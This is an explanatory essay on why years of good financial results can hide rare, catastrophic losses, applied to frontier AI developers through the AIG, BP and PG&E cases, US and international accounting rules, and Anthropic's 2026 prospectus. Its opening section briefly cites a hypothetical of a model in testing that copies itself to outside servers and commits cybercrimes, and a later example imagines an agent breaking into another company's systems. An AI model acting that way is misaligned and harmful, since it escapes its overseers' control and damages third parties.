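# How AI developers account for rare, severe failures that ordinary financial results do not show

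## Why years of good results can hide a rare, severe loss

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models and increasingly sell agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most failures are small, such as a chatbot giving bad advice, but some could be severe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes dangers that include someone using a model to design a biological weapon or disable a power grid. An agent could also act outside its limits. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) imagines a model, still in testing, that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Because many businesses build on the same few models, one fault could reach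 all of them. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), when a shared model fails, every insurer whose business depends on it faces the conditions for a claim at the same time.

A company can run the risk of a rare, severe loss for years and report only growth. The reason is mostly arithmetic, and explaining it requires a few terms from insurance.

### Frequency, severity and heavy tails

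Insurers describe a risk by its frequency, the number of loss events in a period, and its severity, the size of each loss. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, write down the simplest model of this kind for frontier AI. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the size of one of them. If the sizes do not depend on the number of events, the expected loss is the average number of events multiplied by their average size. For a single possible disaster it is the probability multiplied by the cost.

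Very different risks can have the same expected loss. Three thousand mishaps a year at $1 million each cost $3 billion, which is also the expected yearly loss from a 1% yearly chance of losing $300 billion. The mishaps appear in every year's accounts as a cost of doing business, but the disaster appears in almost none. A risk that is very unlikely in any one year but very costly if it happens is called a tail risk. The economist Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, added that tail risks pay well when the disaster doesn't happen. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, thought they were the easiest risks to conceal from investors who see only periodic reports.

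Some kinds of loss have heavy tails, meaning that extreme sizes are more likely than under an exponential distribution, the standard benchmark. Losses from cyber incidents are a well-documented example and are fairly similar to AI losses. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) analyses a commercial database of 132,126 events between 2008 and 2020, of which 4,667 had a recorded loss above zero. The median loss was about $108,000 and the mean about $16.8 million, or roughly 160 times the median, compared with 1.4 times for an exponential distribution. About 85% of the losses were below $2 million, while 0.17%, or roughly eight events, exceeded $1 billion. The largest 0.5% cost about as much as all the rest together. A firm that had suffered twenty losses drawn at random from this collection would have about a 90% chance of having had none of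 those largest losses, in which case its own experience would badly understate the average. The data are limited because companies are reluctant to report cyber incidents and most of the recorded events have no loss figure.

Statisticians use an index, α, to measure how heavy a distribution's tail is. The chance of a loss larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x raised to the power −α. At α = 2, a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely. At α = 1, it is half as likely, so each doubling of size adds as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the expected loss is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects published estimates of α, which range from 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and from 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. Six of the eight banking business lines have estimates below 1, though only two are clearly below 1. Actual losses are always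 finite, but when the index is below 1, the average of past losses keeps jumping as new record losses arrive.

No one has AI loss data of comparable depth. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) draws on public incident databases, litigation and usage figures, and finds that incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses appear to be growing. Its examples run from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to the wrongful-death lawsuits of 2026. It infers that AI losses could become heavy-tailed if developers and their customers do little to control the worst cases. This is an extrapolation from a short public record, and nobody has fitted a distribution to it, but expected losses can rise even as incidents become less frequent. If incidents halve in number and triple in average size, the expected loss rises by half.

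### Two firms with the same accounts

Suppose two hypothetical firms each earn $8 billion in a year without a disaster. They are identical except that one has a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $300 billion, more than 37 years of its profit. That firm's expected loss is $3 billion a year, so its true average earnings are $5 billion a year.

In any year without a disaster, both firms report $8 billion. The risky firm has a 90.4% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of going ten years without one, and in that case the two firms' accounts are identical for the whole decade, even if the risky firm hides nothing. An investor who initially thought each firm equally likely to be the risky one, and then watched one of them go ten years without a disaster, would still put the chance that it is the risky one at about 47%.

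A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund whose managers usually publish their returns but need not disclose how they earned them. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) show that a manager with no skill can copy the results of a skilled one by selling contracts that pay out only if some unlikely event occurs. The income from these sales raises the fund's reported return. If the event occurs, the payout wipes out the fund, but until then its track record is the same as the skilled manager's. To imitate a manager who beats a safe benchmark by 10% every year, the unskilled manager runs a risk of ruin of at most about 9% a year. The imitation therefore has at least a 38.6% chance (1.1 to the power −10) of lasting ten years.

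Foster and Young add that investors fare much the same whether such a manager is a fraud or sincerely believes in his own talent. They conclude that investors cannot tell skilled managers from unskilled ones by track record alone, and that skilled managers need to offer verifiable information about the risks they run. The comparison with AI is limited because the unskilled manager could work out the odds of ruin from the price of the contracts he sells, but no market price shows the odds of an AI catastrophe.

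### What a clean record proves

Outside an invented example nobody knows that the yearly risk is 1%. The practical question is how large a risk could still lie behind a run of good years, and medical statisticians worked out the answer for small drug trials in which no patient came to harm. If the chance of harm is p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p) to the power n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p, which gives the highest risk that the clean record cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

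p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If we apply the same calculation to years instead of patients, a firm that has gone five years without a severe loss could still face a yearly risk of up to about 45%. After ten such years, the risk could still be as high as about 26%. The table shows these upper limits alongside the chance that the risky firm in the example would still have no severe loss on its record.

| Clean years | Highest yearly risk not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance that a firm with a 1% yearly risk has had no disaster |
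|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 50 | 6% | 61% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |

It would take 299 loss-free years to rule out a 1% annual risk on that evidence alone. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, puts the upper limit on the annual risk at 60% after five loss-free years and 30% after ten. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut only for samples above thirty, so short corporate histories need the exact formula.

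The bound is an upper limit, so ten years without a severe loss do not show that a 26% risk is likely. The same record is also compatible with a risk of one in a million.

A developer cannot lower the 26% bound on its yearly risk by counting days instead of years. Ten clean years are 3,650 clean days, which bring the daily bound down to about 0.08%, but over 365 days that compounds to the same 26%. Counting conversations doesn't help either, even when millions have passed without a catastrophe, because the relevant risk is still that of a whole year's worth of them. Pooling the records of several companies helps more. Five developers with ten clean years each would supply fifty years and a bound of about 6%, provided that they all run the same risk and that their failures are independent. Neither condition is safe to assume for firms that copy one another's methods.

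Carter and Woolson's formula also assumes that the risk stays the same from trial to trial. AI developers replace their models every few months and give the new ones more to do, so a 2023 without severe failures is weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have been imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has thought of yet. A loss history covers only the first group, and it can miss events in that group if nobody looked for them. This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of a "no serious effects" finding to ask how thorough the search was and how long it lasted.

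### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have long summarised their exposure with a figure called value at risk. At the 95% level, it is the loss that a firm will not exceed in 95 cases out of 100. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) described it as the most popular measure of its kind and noted the standard complaint that it does not reflect how severe the losses in the far tail are. In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) objected that value at risk gives the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, when most people would want to know the average loss in those cases. They called that average expected shortfall.

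Picture a hundred equally likely versions of next year for the risky firm, and leave its ordinary profit aside. In 99 of them it has no disaster and in one it loses $300 billion. The worst five consist of the disaster and four ordinary years. The smallest loss among those five is zero, so the 95% value at risk is zero, exactly as for the safe firm. It would still be zero if the disaster cost $3 trillion. The average over the same five is

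(1% × $300 billion + 4% × $0) ÷ 5% = $60 billion

and the safe firm's is zero. Expected shortfall separates the two firms; value at risk does not.

Acerbi and Tasche's definition counts exactly the worst 5% of the probability, subtracting any surplus cases at the value-at-risk threshold. The subtraction matters when many outcomes are tied at the threshold, as they are here. The threshold is zero, so averaging every outcome at or beyond it would include all hundred years and give $3 billion.

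Raising the confidence level does not solve the problem. The risky firm's value at risk is still zero at 99% and becomes $300 billion at any higher level, so the result depends on where the analyst sets the level relative to an unknown probability. The value at risk of a whole company can also exceed the sum of the figures for its parts. Suppose a developer has six products, each with an independent 1% chance of a $300 billion disaster. Each product alone has a 95% value at risk of zero. Together they have a 5.9% chance of at least one disaster, so the company's 95% value at risk is $300 billion. Acerbi and Tasche give a similar warning about a bank that sets capital aside branch by branch. With expected shortfall, the figure for the whole is never more than the sum of the figures for the parts.

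Expected shortfall has its own problems, though. It is infinite if the tail is so heavy that the average loss is infinite. Its forecasts are also hard to check. *Expected Shortfall Factor Models* (2026) notes that no scoring rule can grade them on their own, although one can grade them jointly with forecasts of value at risk. The largest problem is that both measures depend on a distribution that somebody has to supply. If an analyst uses only ten disaster-free years of company results, neither measure will include any loss from the disaster. The earlier calculation gave $60 billion because its inputs included a 1% chance of a $300 billion loss.

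### Who bears the loss

The example so far assumes that the firm pays the whole $300 billion. In a real disaster, others would bear part of the cost, and the developer's accounts would include only the company's own share: damages, fines, repairs, refunds and lost sales. Even these would appear only once accounting rules allowed them to be recorded. Shareholders would lose separately as their shares fell in value, a loss the company does not record as a cost. Limited liability caps that loss at what the shares were worth.

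For everyone else, Trout sorts accidents by whether the victims are customers or third parties, and by whether the harm is small and frequent or large and rare, with the line at $100 million. His large accident for customers is a coding agent that one firm buys from another and that introduces a bug into a core technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns. The buyer's losses land in the buyer's books. They reach the developer's only so far as a contract or a court sends them back. Among strangers, the small case is a model that reproduces somebody's copyrighted text, and the large one is the escaped model committing cybercrimes. (The line between the groups blurs quickly, since people who depend on the broken platform may never have bought anything from either firm.)

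Trout expects market pressure to be least effective against large accidents that harm third parties, because third parties, unlike customers, can't respond to a product they fear is unsafe by paying less for it or going elsewhere. He works for a company that underwrites AI risk and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is standard in the economics of accidents.

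Friedman doubts that any AI firm could pay for harm on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. The victims bear whatever the firm cannot pay. Suppose the risky firm could pay at most $60 billion of a $300 billion loss. Its own expected loss would drop from $3 billion a year to $0.6 billion, and the other $2.4 billion a year would fall on other people. Even if the firm deducted its own expected loss from its earnings every year, it would report average earnings of $7.4 billion, compared with $5 billion when everyone's losses are counted.

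## What the accounts of AIG, BP and PG&E showed before their disasters

The two firms compared above are invented, but real companies have reported years of good profits while running a similar risk. The insurer AIG needed a government rescue in September 2008. The oil company BP lost control of a deep-sea well in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. PG&E, the utility that supplies much of northern California, went bankrupt in January 2019 over wildfire claims. All three had to publish accounts, so anyone can look up what investors could read before each disaster.

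### AIG: fees without a reserve

A large part of AIG's losses came from its AIG Financial Products unit, which sold credit default swaps. The seller of a credit default swap collects a regular fee and promises to compensate the buyer if a particular debt goes unpaid. Most of AIG's swaps covered large pools of loans or bonds, and AIG had to pay only after losses on a pool passed a threshold. It set the thresholds so high that the layer of risk just below them typically earned the top credit rating, AAA.

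In its examination report *AIG Financial Products, Inc* (2006), AIG's federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, put the unit's credit revenue at $408 million in 2004 and $450 million in 2005. The unit generally recorded this revenue on an accrual basis, counting the fees as income gradually over the life of each contract. An insurer must set aside a reserve for claims on an ordinary policy, but no such rule applied to the swaps because the law did not treat them as insurance. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, found that the unit had made no provision for any fall in the swaps' value, so its accounts included the fees but no allowance for losses. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the commission believed that insurance regulation would have forced AIG to hold adequate capital against the swaps.

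AIG's *Form 8-K* (2007) reported group net income of $14.05 billion for 2006, up from $10.48 billion the year before, and the company's chief executive called 2006 "a remarkable year".

AIG disclosed its swaps in its *2006 Form 10-K*, the annual report that US companies file with the stock-market regulator. The report put the company's credit derivatives at $483.6 billion, nearly five times its shareholders' equity, and described the likelihood of having to pay on any of these contracts as "remote, even in severe recessionary market scenarios". Its risk factors section covered hurricanes, pandemics and the aircraft-leasing arm's dependence on Boeing and Airbus, but did not mention credit default swaps. AIG had modelled a 1% chance of losing more than $3.2 billion to hurricanes and other windstorms in any year, after reinsurance, but the passage on the swaps has no such figure. The unit's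 value at risk also left out credit, because AIG based it only on interest rates, shares, commodities and currencies.

The AIG unit used a model to predict, with 99.85% confidence, that it would suffer no realised loss on the safest layers of the debt it covered. Like any value-at-risk figure, this did not show how large the losses might be in the remaining 0.15% of cases. It also covered only realised losses, but AIG could run out of cash before any of the debt went unpaid, because it had agreed to hand over collateral if the debt fell in price or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself.

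In its *Targeted Review of AIG* (April 2007), the Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's supervisor, also judged the risk in the swaps to be low, partly because the portfolio was diversified. The Lowy Institute's *New data how global financial crisis began* quotes Joseph Cassano, the head of the unit responsible for the swaps, telling investors in August 2007 that he could not see "losing one dollar in any of those transactions".

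Three months later, in November 2007, AIG reported its first loss on the swaps, a $352 million fall in their market value during the third quarter, and said it was still "highly unlikely" to have to make payments on them. On 5 December Cassano estimated the loss so far at about $1.5 billion. According to the *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), one of the calculations behind that estimate included a $3.6 billion adjustment for a supposed gap between the value of the swaps and the value of the underlying bonds. On 11 February 2008 AIG dropped the adjustment because it could not measure the gap reliably, and disclosed that its auditors had found a material weakness in how it valued the swaps (Calculated Risk, 2008, *AIG "material weakness" in CDS Accounting*). The loss for 2007 was $11.47 billion, nearly all of it in the fourth quarter.

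AIG lost $99.3 billion in 2008, including $28.6 billion on the swaps. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) shows that AIG also lost about $21 billion that year from a business that lent out bonds belonging to its life insurance companies. AIG received cash in exchange for the bonds and put much of it into securities tied to mortgages. When the borrowers wanted their cash back, AIG could not sell those securities at an acceptable price.

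AIG lost about $40 billion on the swaps in 2007 and 2008, or 89 years of credit revenue at the 2005 rate of $450 million a year. These losses were falls in market value, and AIG's executives argued that the debt would eventually be repaid in full. McDonald and Paulson followed the securities until October 2014 and found that some had permanently lost part of their principal, so the executives were wrong about at least those.

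### BP: counting the wrong accidents

On 2 February 2010, BP's *Group results Fourth quarter and full year 2009* reported a replacement cost profit of $14.0 billion, down from $25.6 billion in 2008. This measure excludes gains and losses from changes in the value of the oil that BP holds in stock. The chief executive, Tony Hayward, attributed the fall mainly to weaker market conditions. He called 2009 "a very good year for BP" in the company's *4Q 2009 Results presentation to the Financial Community*. Eleven weeks later, the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven people and began one of the largest oil spills in history.

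BP's safety figures had looked good too. Process Engineering's *BP reports "sharp" upturn in profits* gives the company's rate of recordable injuries, roughly those that need more than first aid, as 0.34 in 2009, 20% better than in 2008. BP's table shows that the number of such injuries fell from 1,067 in 2006 to 665 in 2009. It also shows that deaths among contractors rose from 3 in 2008 to 18 in 2009, even as the injury rate improved. Most of the 18 died in one helicopter crash in the North Sea, which killed more contractors than had died in the previous three years together.

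Companies often use injury rates because injuries are common enough, at hundreds a year, to show whether things are getting better. But most injuries come from falls, vehicles and hand tools, whereas a blowout depends on the pressure in the well, the cement that seals it and the valves that should close it. Better gloves and handrails can reduce injuries, but they don't affect any of the causes of a blowout. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, had already made this criticism of BP after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed fifteen people in 2005. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its US refineries were under control.

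BP warned investors, but only in general terms, that an accident could kill people and damage the environment. Its risk factors took up three pages of the 2009 annual report, according to BP's *Annual Financial Report* (2010). They took up six pages in the next year's report, after the disaster.

BP bought little outside insurance and mostly self-insured, meaning it would pay any losses from its own money. This can be sensible for a company of its size, but it meant that BP's accounts included no insurance premiums for most of its exposure. Those premiums would have been a yearly cost reflecting an outside insurer's estimate of the risk. The spill first entered BP's accounts in July 2010, with a charge of $32.2 billion. By 2018 the total had reached about $65 billion before tax, more than four and a half times BP's profit for 2009.

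### PG&E: a liability that did not exist yet

PG&E earned about $1.4 billion in 2016 and $1.6 billion in 2017. In October 2017 wildfires burned across northern California, and investigators began to examine whether the company's power lines had started them. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, California courts can hold a utility liable for property damage its equipment causes, even if the utility was not negligent. In its *2017 Annual Report*, PG&E acknowledged that it could face "substantial liability" if its equipment was involved, even if it had met every requirement. It added that nobody had yet determined the causes.

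Accounting rules do not let a company record a loss from an event that has not happened, so a utility records nothing for next year's fires, even if a fire is likely and its cost would be enormous. After a fire, the utility records a loss only if the loss is probable and can be estimated. PG&E therefore reported its 2017 profit without any charge for the October fires. Investors reacted before there was a charge, and PG&E mentioned in the same annual report that California's investor-owned utilities had lost as much as $20 billion in market value.

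PG&E recorded its first charge, of $2.5 billion, in the second quarter of 2018, about nine months after the fires. That November the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy on 29 January 2019, when the $2.5 billion was still the only charge for these fires in its published accounts. A month later PG&E (2019) raised the total to $14.0 billion. This was the low end of its estimated range, and it warned that the full liability could exceed $30 billion.

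PG&E eventually settled the fire claims for about $25.5 billion, nearly sixteen times its 2017 profit. Its liability insurance covered roughly $840 million for the 2017 fires and $1.4 billion for the Camp Fire, together less than a tenth of the settlement. Victims received part of their compensation in PG&E shares, so its value depended on how well the company did afterwards.

By September 2017, before the October fires, about 3,770 people were suing PG&E over a fire in 2015. Investors could have learned from PG&E's past losses that its equipment might start fires, but not that two fire seasons in a row would cost the company more than a decade of profits.

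### The figures side by side

| | AIG | BP | PG&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit in the two years before | $10.5 billion (2005), $14.0 billion (2006) | $25.6 billion (2008), $14.0 billion (2009) | $1.4 billion (2016), $1.6 billion (2017, the year of the first fires) |
| What the company told investors | Payment on any swap "remote" | General warnings about accidents | "Substantial liability" possible, but only after the 2017 fires |
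| Insurance or reserves | No reserve for the swaps, occasional hedges | Mostly self-insured | About $2.2 billion of insurance |
| First charge | $352 million, November 2007, ten months before the rescue | $32.2 billion, July 2010, three months after the blowout | $2.5 billion, July 2018, nine months after the first fires |
| Eventual cost | About $40 billion on swaps in 2007–08 and $21 billion on securities lending in 2008 | About $65 billion | About $25.5 billion in settlements |

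The costs are not strictly comparable. AIG's are accounting losses, part of which it later recovered, while BP's and PG&E's are mostly cleanup costs and payments to other people. The US government made up to $182.3 billion available to AIG, but that was the size of the rescue, not the loss, and the government later got its money back with a gain.

Of the three companies, only AIG showed a loss in its accounts before the disaster. It had to revalue its swap contracts as market prices changed, so losses appeared in its accounts before it had to compensate anyone for a default. Neither BP nor PG&E had a contract or market price that reflected the risk of a future accident. AI developers are closer to BP and PG&E in this respect.

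### What disasters cannot teach about frequency

This section covers AIG, BP and PG&E because each had a disaster. If 1,000 companies have good profits and ten of them later suffer a disaster, someone who studies only those ten will find that all of them had good results beforehand. The other 990 did too, so good results don't distinguish the two groups. The three cases show that strong profits can hide a tail risk, but working out whether this happens to one profitable company in ten or one in ten thousand would also require data on the companies where nothing went wrong.

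Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Readers of AIG's 2006 annual report now know to look for the swaps, but the report mentioned them among hurricanes, earthquakes, terrorism and avian flu, with nothing to show a reader in March 2007 which of these risks deserved attention.

A better method is to compare a failed company with similar ones that survived. McDonald and Paulson make a limited comparison of this kind for securities lending. In 2007 AIG lent out 19% of the assets of its domestic life insurers, while MetLife, another active lender, never exceeded 10%. AIG had also put 65% of the cash it received into securities sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults. Lenders in an industry survey had put an average of 33% into mortgage-backed and similar securities, a somewhat broader category. AIG published the 65% figure in its annual report for 2007, about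 six months before the rescue. One comparison cannot establish a general rule, but this one suggests that investors would have learned more from details of AIG's holdings than from its profits.

AI developers face a further difficulty because they have no past losses on this scale to work from. The older industries had some history, though they still misjudged how large their losses would be. AIG's modellers could test their swaps against the worst recession since the Second World War, oil companies knew of earlier blowouts, and PG&E had the claims from 2015.

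## What accounting rules let a developer record

PG&E followed US accounting rules when it took nine months to record a charge for the 2017 fires. AI developers in the United States prepare their accounts under the same rules, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) maintains. The substance of the section on uncertain losses, ASC 450-20, dates from 1975.

### The US test

Before a company can accrue a loss, meaning record it as a cost before paying it, its accountants have to answer three questions.

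1. Had the event behind the loss already happened by the balance sheet date, the last day that the accounts cover?
2. Is the loss probable? ASC 450-20 defines "probable" as likely, "remote" as having only a slight chance, and "reasonably possible" as anything in between. It gives no percentages, though accountants often take "probable" to mean a chance of about 70% or more.
3. Can the company reasonably estimate the amount? If it has only a range, it accrues the best estimate within the range, or the low end if no figure is better than the others.

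If an event has happened, a loss from it is probable, and the company can reasonably estimate the amount, the company deducts the loss from its profit and adds a liability to its balance sheet. If the event has happened but the loss is only reasonably possible, or nobody can estimate it, the company describes it in a note to the accounts. The note must give an estimate of the possible loss or state that the company cannot make one. A company also needs a note if it is reasonably possible that it will lose more than it has recorded. It can usually leave out losses that have only a remote chance of occurring.

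PG&E's $14.0 billion charge in early 2019 followed the low-end rule.

The test for accruing a loss depends on how likely the loss is, not on the expected loss. A company with a 90% chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit accrues the whole $1 million. If it instead had a 10% chance of losing a $100 billion lawsuit, it would accrue nothing and disclose the lawsuit in a note, although its expected loss would be $10 billion.

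ASC 450-20 forbids accruals for "general or unspecified business risks" and does not require companies to disclose them in a note. A company may earmark part of its past profits for disasters, but this does not reduce the profit it reports. Being uninsured does not allow an accrual either, because the company has not lost anything until an accident happens.

### The international rule, and why insurers get no exception

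A developer listed in London or Paris would normally follow IAS 37, the International Accounting Standards Board's equivalent standard. Under IAS 37, a developer accrues a loss, called a provision, when it has a present obligation from a past event, payment is probable and it can estimate the amount reliably. "Probable" here means more likely than not, so a developer with a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit would normally record a provision under IAS 37 but might only disclose the lawsuit in a note in the United States. The amount can differ too. If every figure between $14 billion and $30 billion is equally likely, the developer would normally record the midpoint of $22 billion under IAS 37 and the minimum of $14 billion under the US rule.

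The two standards agree about future catastrophes. Without a past event there is no obligation, and so nothing to record.

This applies even to insurers, whose business is paying for disasters. When FASB wrote the rule in the 1970s, some people argued that property insurers should charge a little against profit each year for hurricanes, since they are predictable over a long enough period. FASB refused because a storm that strikes next year has damaged nothing by the end of this year, and it may hit customers who have not yet bought policies. Insurers do hold back premiums for the unexpired part of each policy, and they reserve for accidents that have happened but have not been reported. International insurance standards have banned general catastrophe reserves since 2005. The ban is a policy choice, and German law still makes many insurers build up an equalisation reserve in good years for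 their domestic accounts.

### Four cases

What a developer can record for a filed copyright suit depends on how likely it is to lose and how much, because the copying has already happened. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, lists pending claims from music publishers, authors who opted out of an earlier settlement, Canadian news publishers and the website Reddit, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. The music publishers want unspecified damages. Anthropic writes that it "intends to defend itself vigorously" and gives no total for what it might owe. An investor therefore learns that the suits exist but not whether they might cost $50 million or $5 billion. Developers also have a reason not to publish an estimate, because the people suing them could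 use it as a starting point for negotiation.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all promise to cover the legal costs of certain business customers who are sued over copyright in a model's output. These promises fall under ASC 460, the standard on guarantees. The developer must disclose them, but it records a cost only when a claim passes the ASC 450-20 test. ASC 460 is generally stricter than this. A company that guarantees someone else's debt, for example, must record the guarantee at fair value on the day it makes it, even if it will probably never pay. For a $100 million loan with a 2% chance of total default, that would be at least about $2 million, which is close to recording an expected loss. FASB exempts a software seller's promise about intellectual property from the fair-value requirement and treats it much like a product warranty.

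Software companies commonly state in the notes to their financial statements that they cannot estimate the most they might pay under their promises to indemnify customers, and they record no liability. This practice may be a poor guide for an AI developer, because one ruling against a widely used model could trigger claims under thousands of these promises at once. Contracts can cap what the developer owes, but The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic warns its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do.

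**A breach found after the period ends.** Anthropic's latest accounts run to 30 September 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the company checked for later events up to 2 November. Suppose a developer with the same dates found out on 15 October that one of its agents had broken into another company's systems on 20 September. The break-in happened before the quarter ended, so the cost belongs in the third quarter if the loss is probable and the developer can estimate it. If the agent broke in on 5 October instead, third-quarter profit stays the same, and the developer adds a note only if readers would be misled without one. If the break-in happened on 20 September but nobody could have known about it until 10 November, the cost normally goes into the fourth quarter, so slow detection also delays recording.

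The rules require a past event, so a developer cannot record a loss for a catastrophe that has not happened, however likely it is, just as PG&E cannot record one for next year's wildfires. The case is less clear if the cause already exists, such as an undiscovered flaw in a model that customers are using. An accountant might argue that releasing the model was the past event, but the loss would still have to be probable, and a tail risk by definition is not. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its risk factors, but under these rules its accounts contain no matching figure.

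### Bartz v. Anthropic: a loss that reached the books

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued in August 2024. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, but that this did not excuse building a library from pirated copies. The following month he let the authors sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners. By September Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 works.

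At the end of 2022 the event had happened, but nobody had sued. When nobody has made a claim yet, ASC 450-20 requires a note only if a claim is probable and a loss is reasonably possible. At the end of 2024 the suit was a few months old and Anthropic had a serious defence. A company in that position normally discloses the suit in a note but records no charge.

After the June ruling, a loss looked much more likely, but the possible amounts varied widely. US copyright law ordinarily allows damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 works, the total would be between $360 million and $72 billion. A company with no better estimate would have accrued $360 million, about a quarter of the eventual settlement. The settlement fixed the amount, so the rule required the full charge in the 2025 accounts.

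According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic paid $300 million during 2025 and carried the other $1.2 billion as a current liability on 30 June 2026, which normally means it expected to pay within a year. It also owes the interest earned on the settlement money. Anthropic had therefore recorded the full $1.5 billion before the court approved the settlement in July 2026. It did not need to wait for approval because the loss was already probable and its size was known.

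These figures do not show whether insurers contributed. Under US rules, a company generally records expected insurance money as a separate asset once payment is probable, rather than subtracting it from the liability. NDTV Profit's account of the filing mentions no insurance payment.

The charge equalled about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and came three to four years after the downloads, even though the downloads had already happened and the lawyers could eventually count the works. For a disaster that has not happened, a developer has no past event to base a charge on and nothing comparable to count.

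### Anthropic's losses in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic was a private company until it filed for its listing, so outsiders could not read its accounts before October 2026. The 2025 figures below come from The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Rijo and from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Most of the later figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, and the nine-month revaluation comes from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The third-quarter revaluation is the nine-month figure minus the half-year figure.

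| $ billion | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Operating loss | over 8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and related instruments | about 34 | 72.4 | 21.9 | 94.3 |
| Net loss | about 42 | 80.7 | 23.3 | 104.0 |

Most of Anthropic's net loss comes from raising money through convertible notes, a kind of debt that later turns into shares. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that the notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and that Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss because the notes count as debt. If a company sells $1 billion of notes and the shares they convert into become worth $3 billion, it reports a $2 billion loss without paying out any cash. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, since they end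 up with a smaller part of the company, but the loss arises because the business is doing well.

The Substack commentator thezvi therefore sets the revaluations aside and considers Anthropic profitable for the purposes that matter most. Anthropic's operating results are close to break-even. It earned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

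None of these measures includes an allowance for a future catastrophe. Suppose Anthropic ran the same risk as the risky firm in the earlier example, a 1% yearly chance of a $300 billion disaster. (The 1% is invented, and nobody has published such an estimate for Anthropic.) The expected loss over nine months would be about $2.25 billion, which is only 2% of the net loss but nearly twice the operating loss.

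Under the revaluation rule, Anthropic would record a gain if investors began to fear a catastrophe while the notes were still outstanding, because its shares would lose value and so would the notes.

Anthropic has money to pay for a large loss. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But it has also promised much of its future income to suppliers.

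### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Purchase commitments are only about a third of the total, although news reports sometimes use the term for the whole sum. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts purchase commitments at $313.8 billion in one place and $320 billion in another, and adds that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under contracts with no fixed amount. Mint reports a slightly later total of $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030.

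Very little of this committed spending is a liability yet. A company that has signed a contract for computing power in 2032 owes nothing for it until the supplier provides it, and a lease goes onto the balance sheet only when the equipment becomes available for use. Until then, the commitments appear in a table of contractual obligations. Accountants can assign an amount to events as far off as 2045 if a contract fixes the price.

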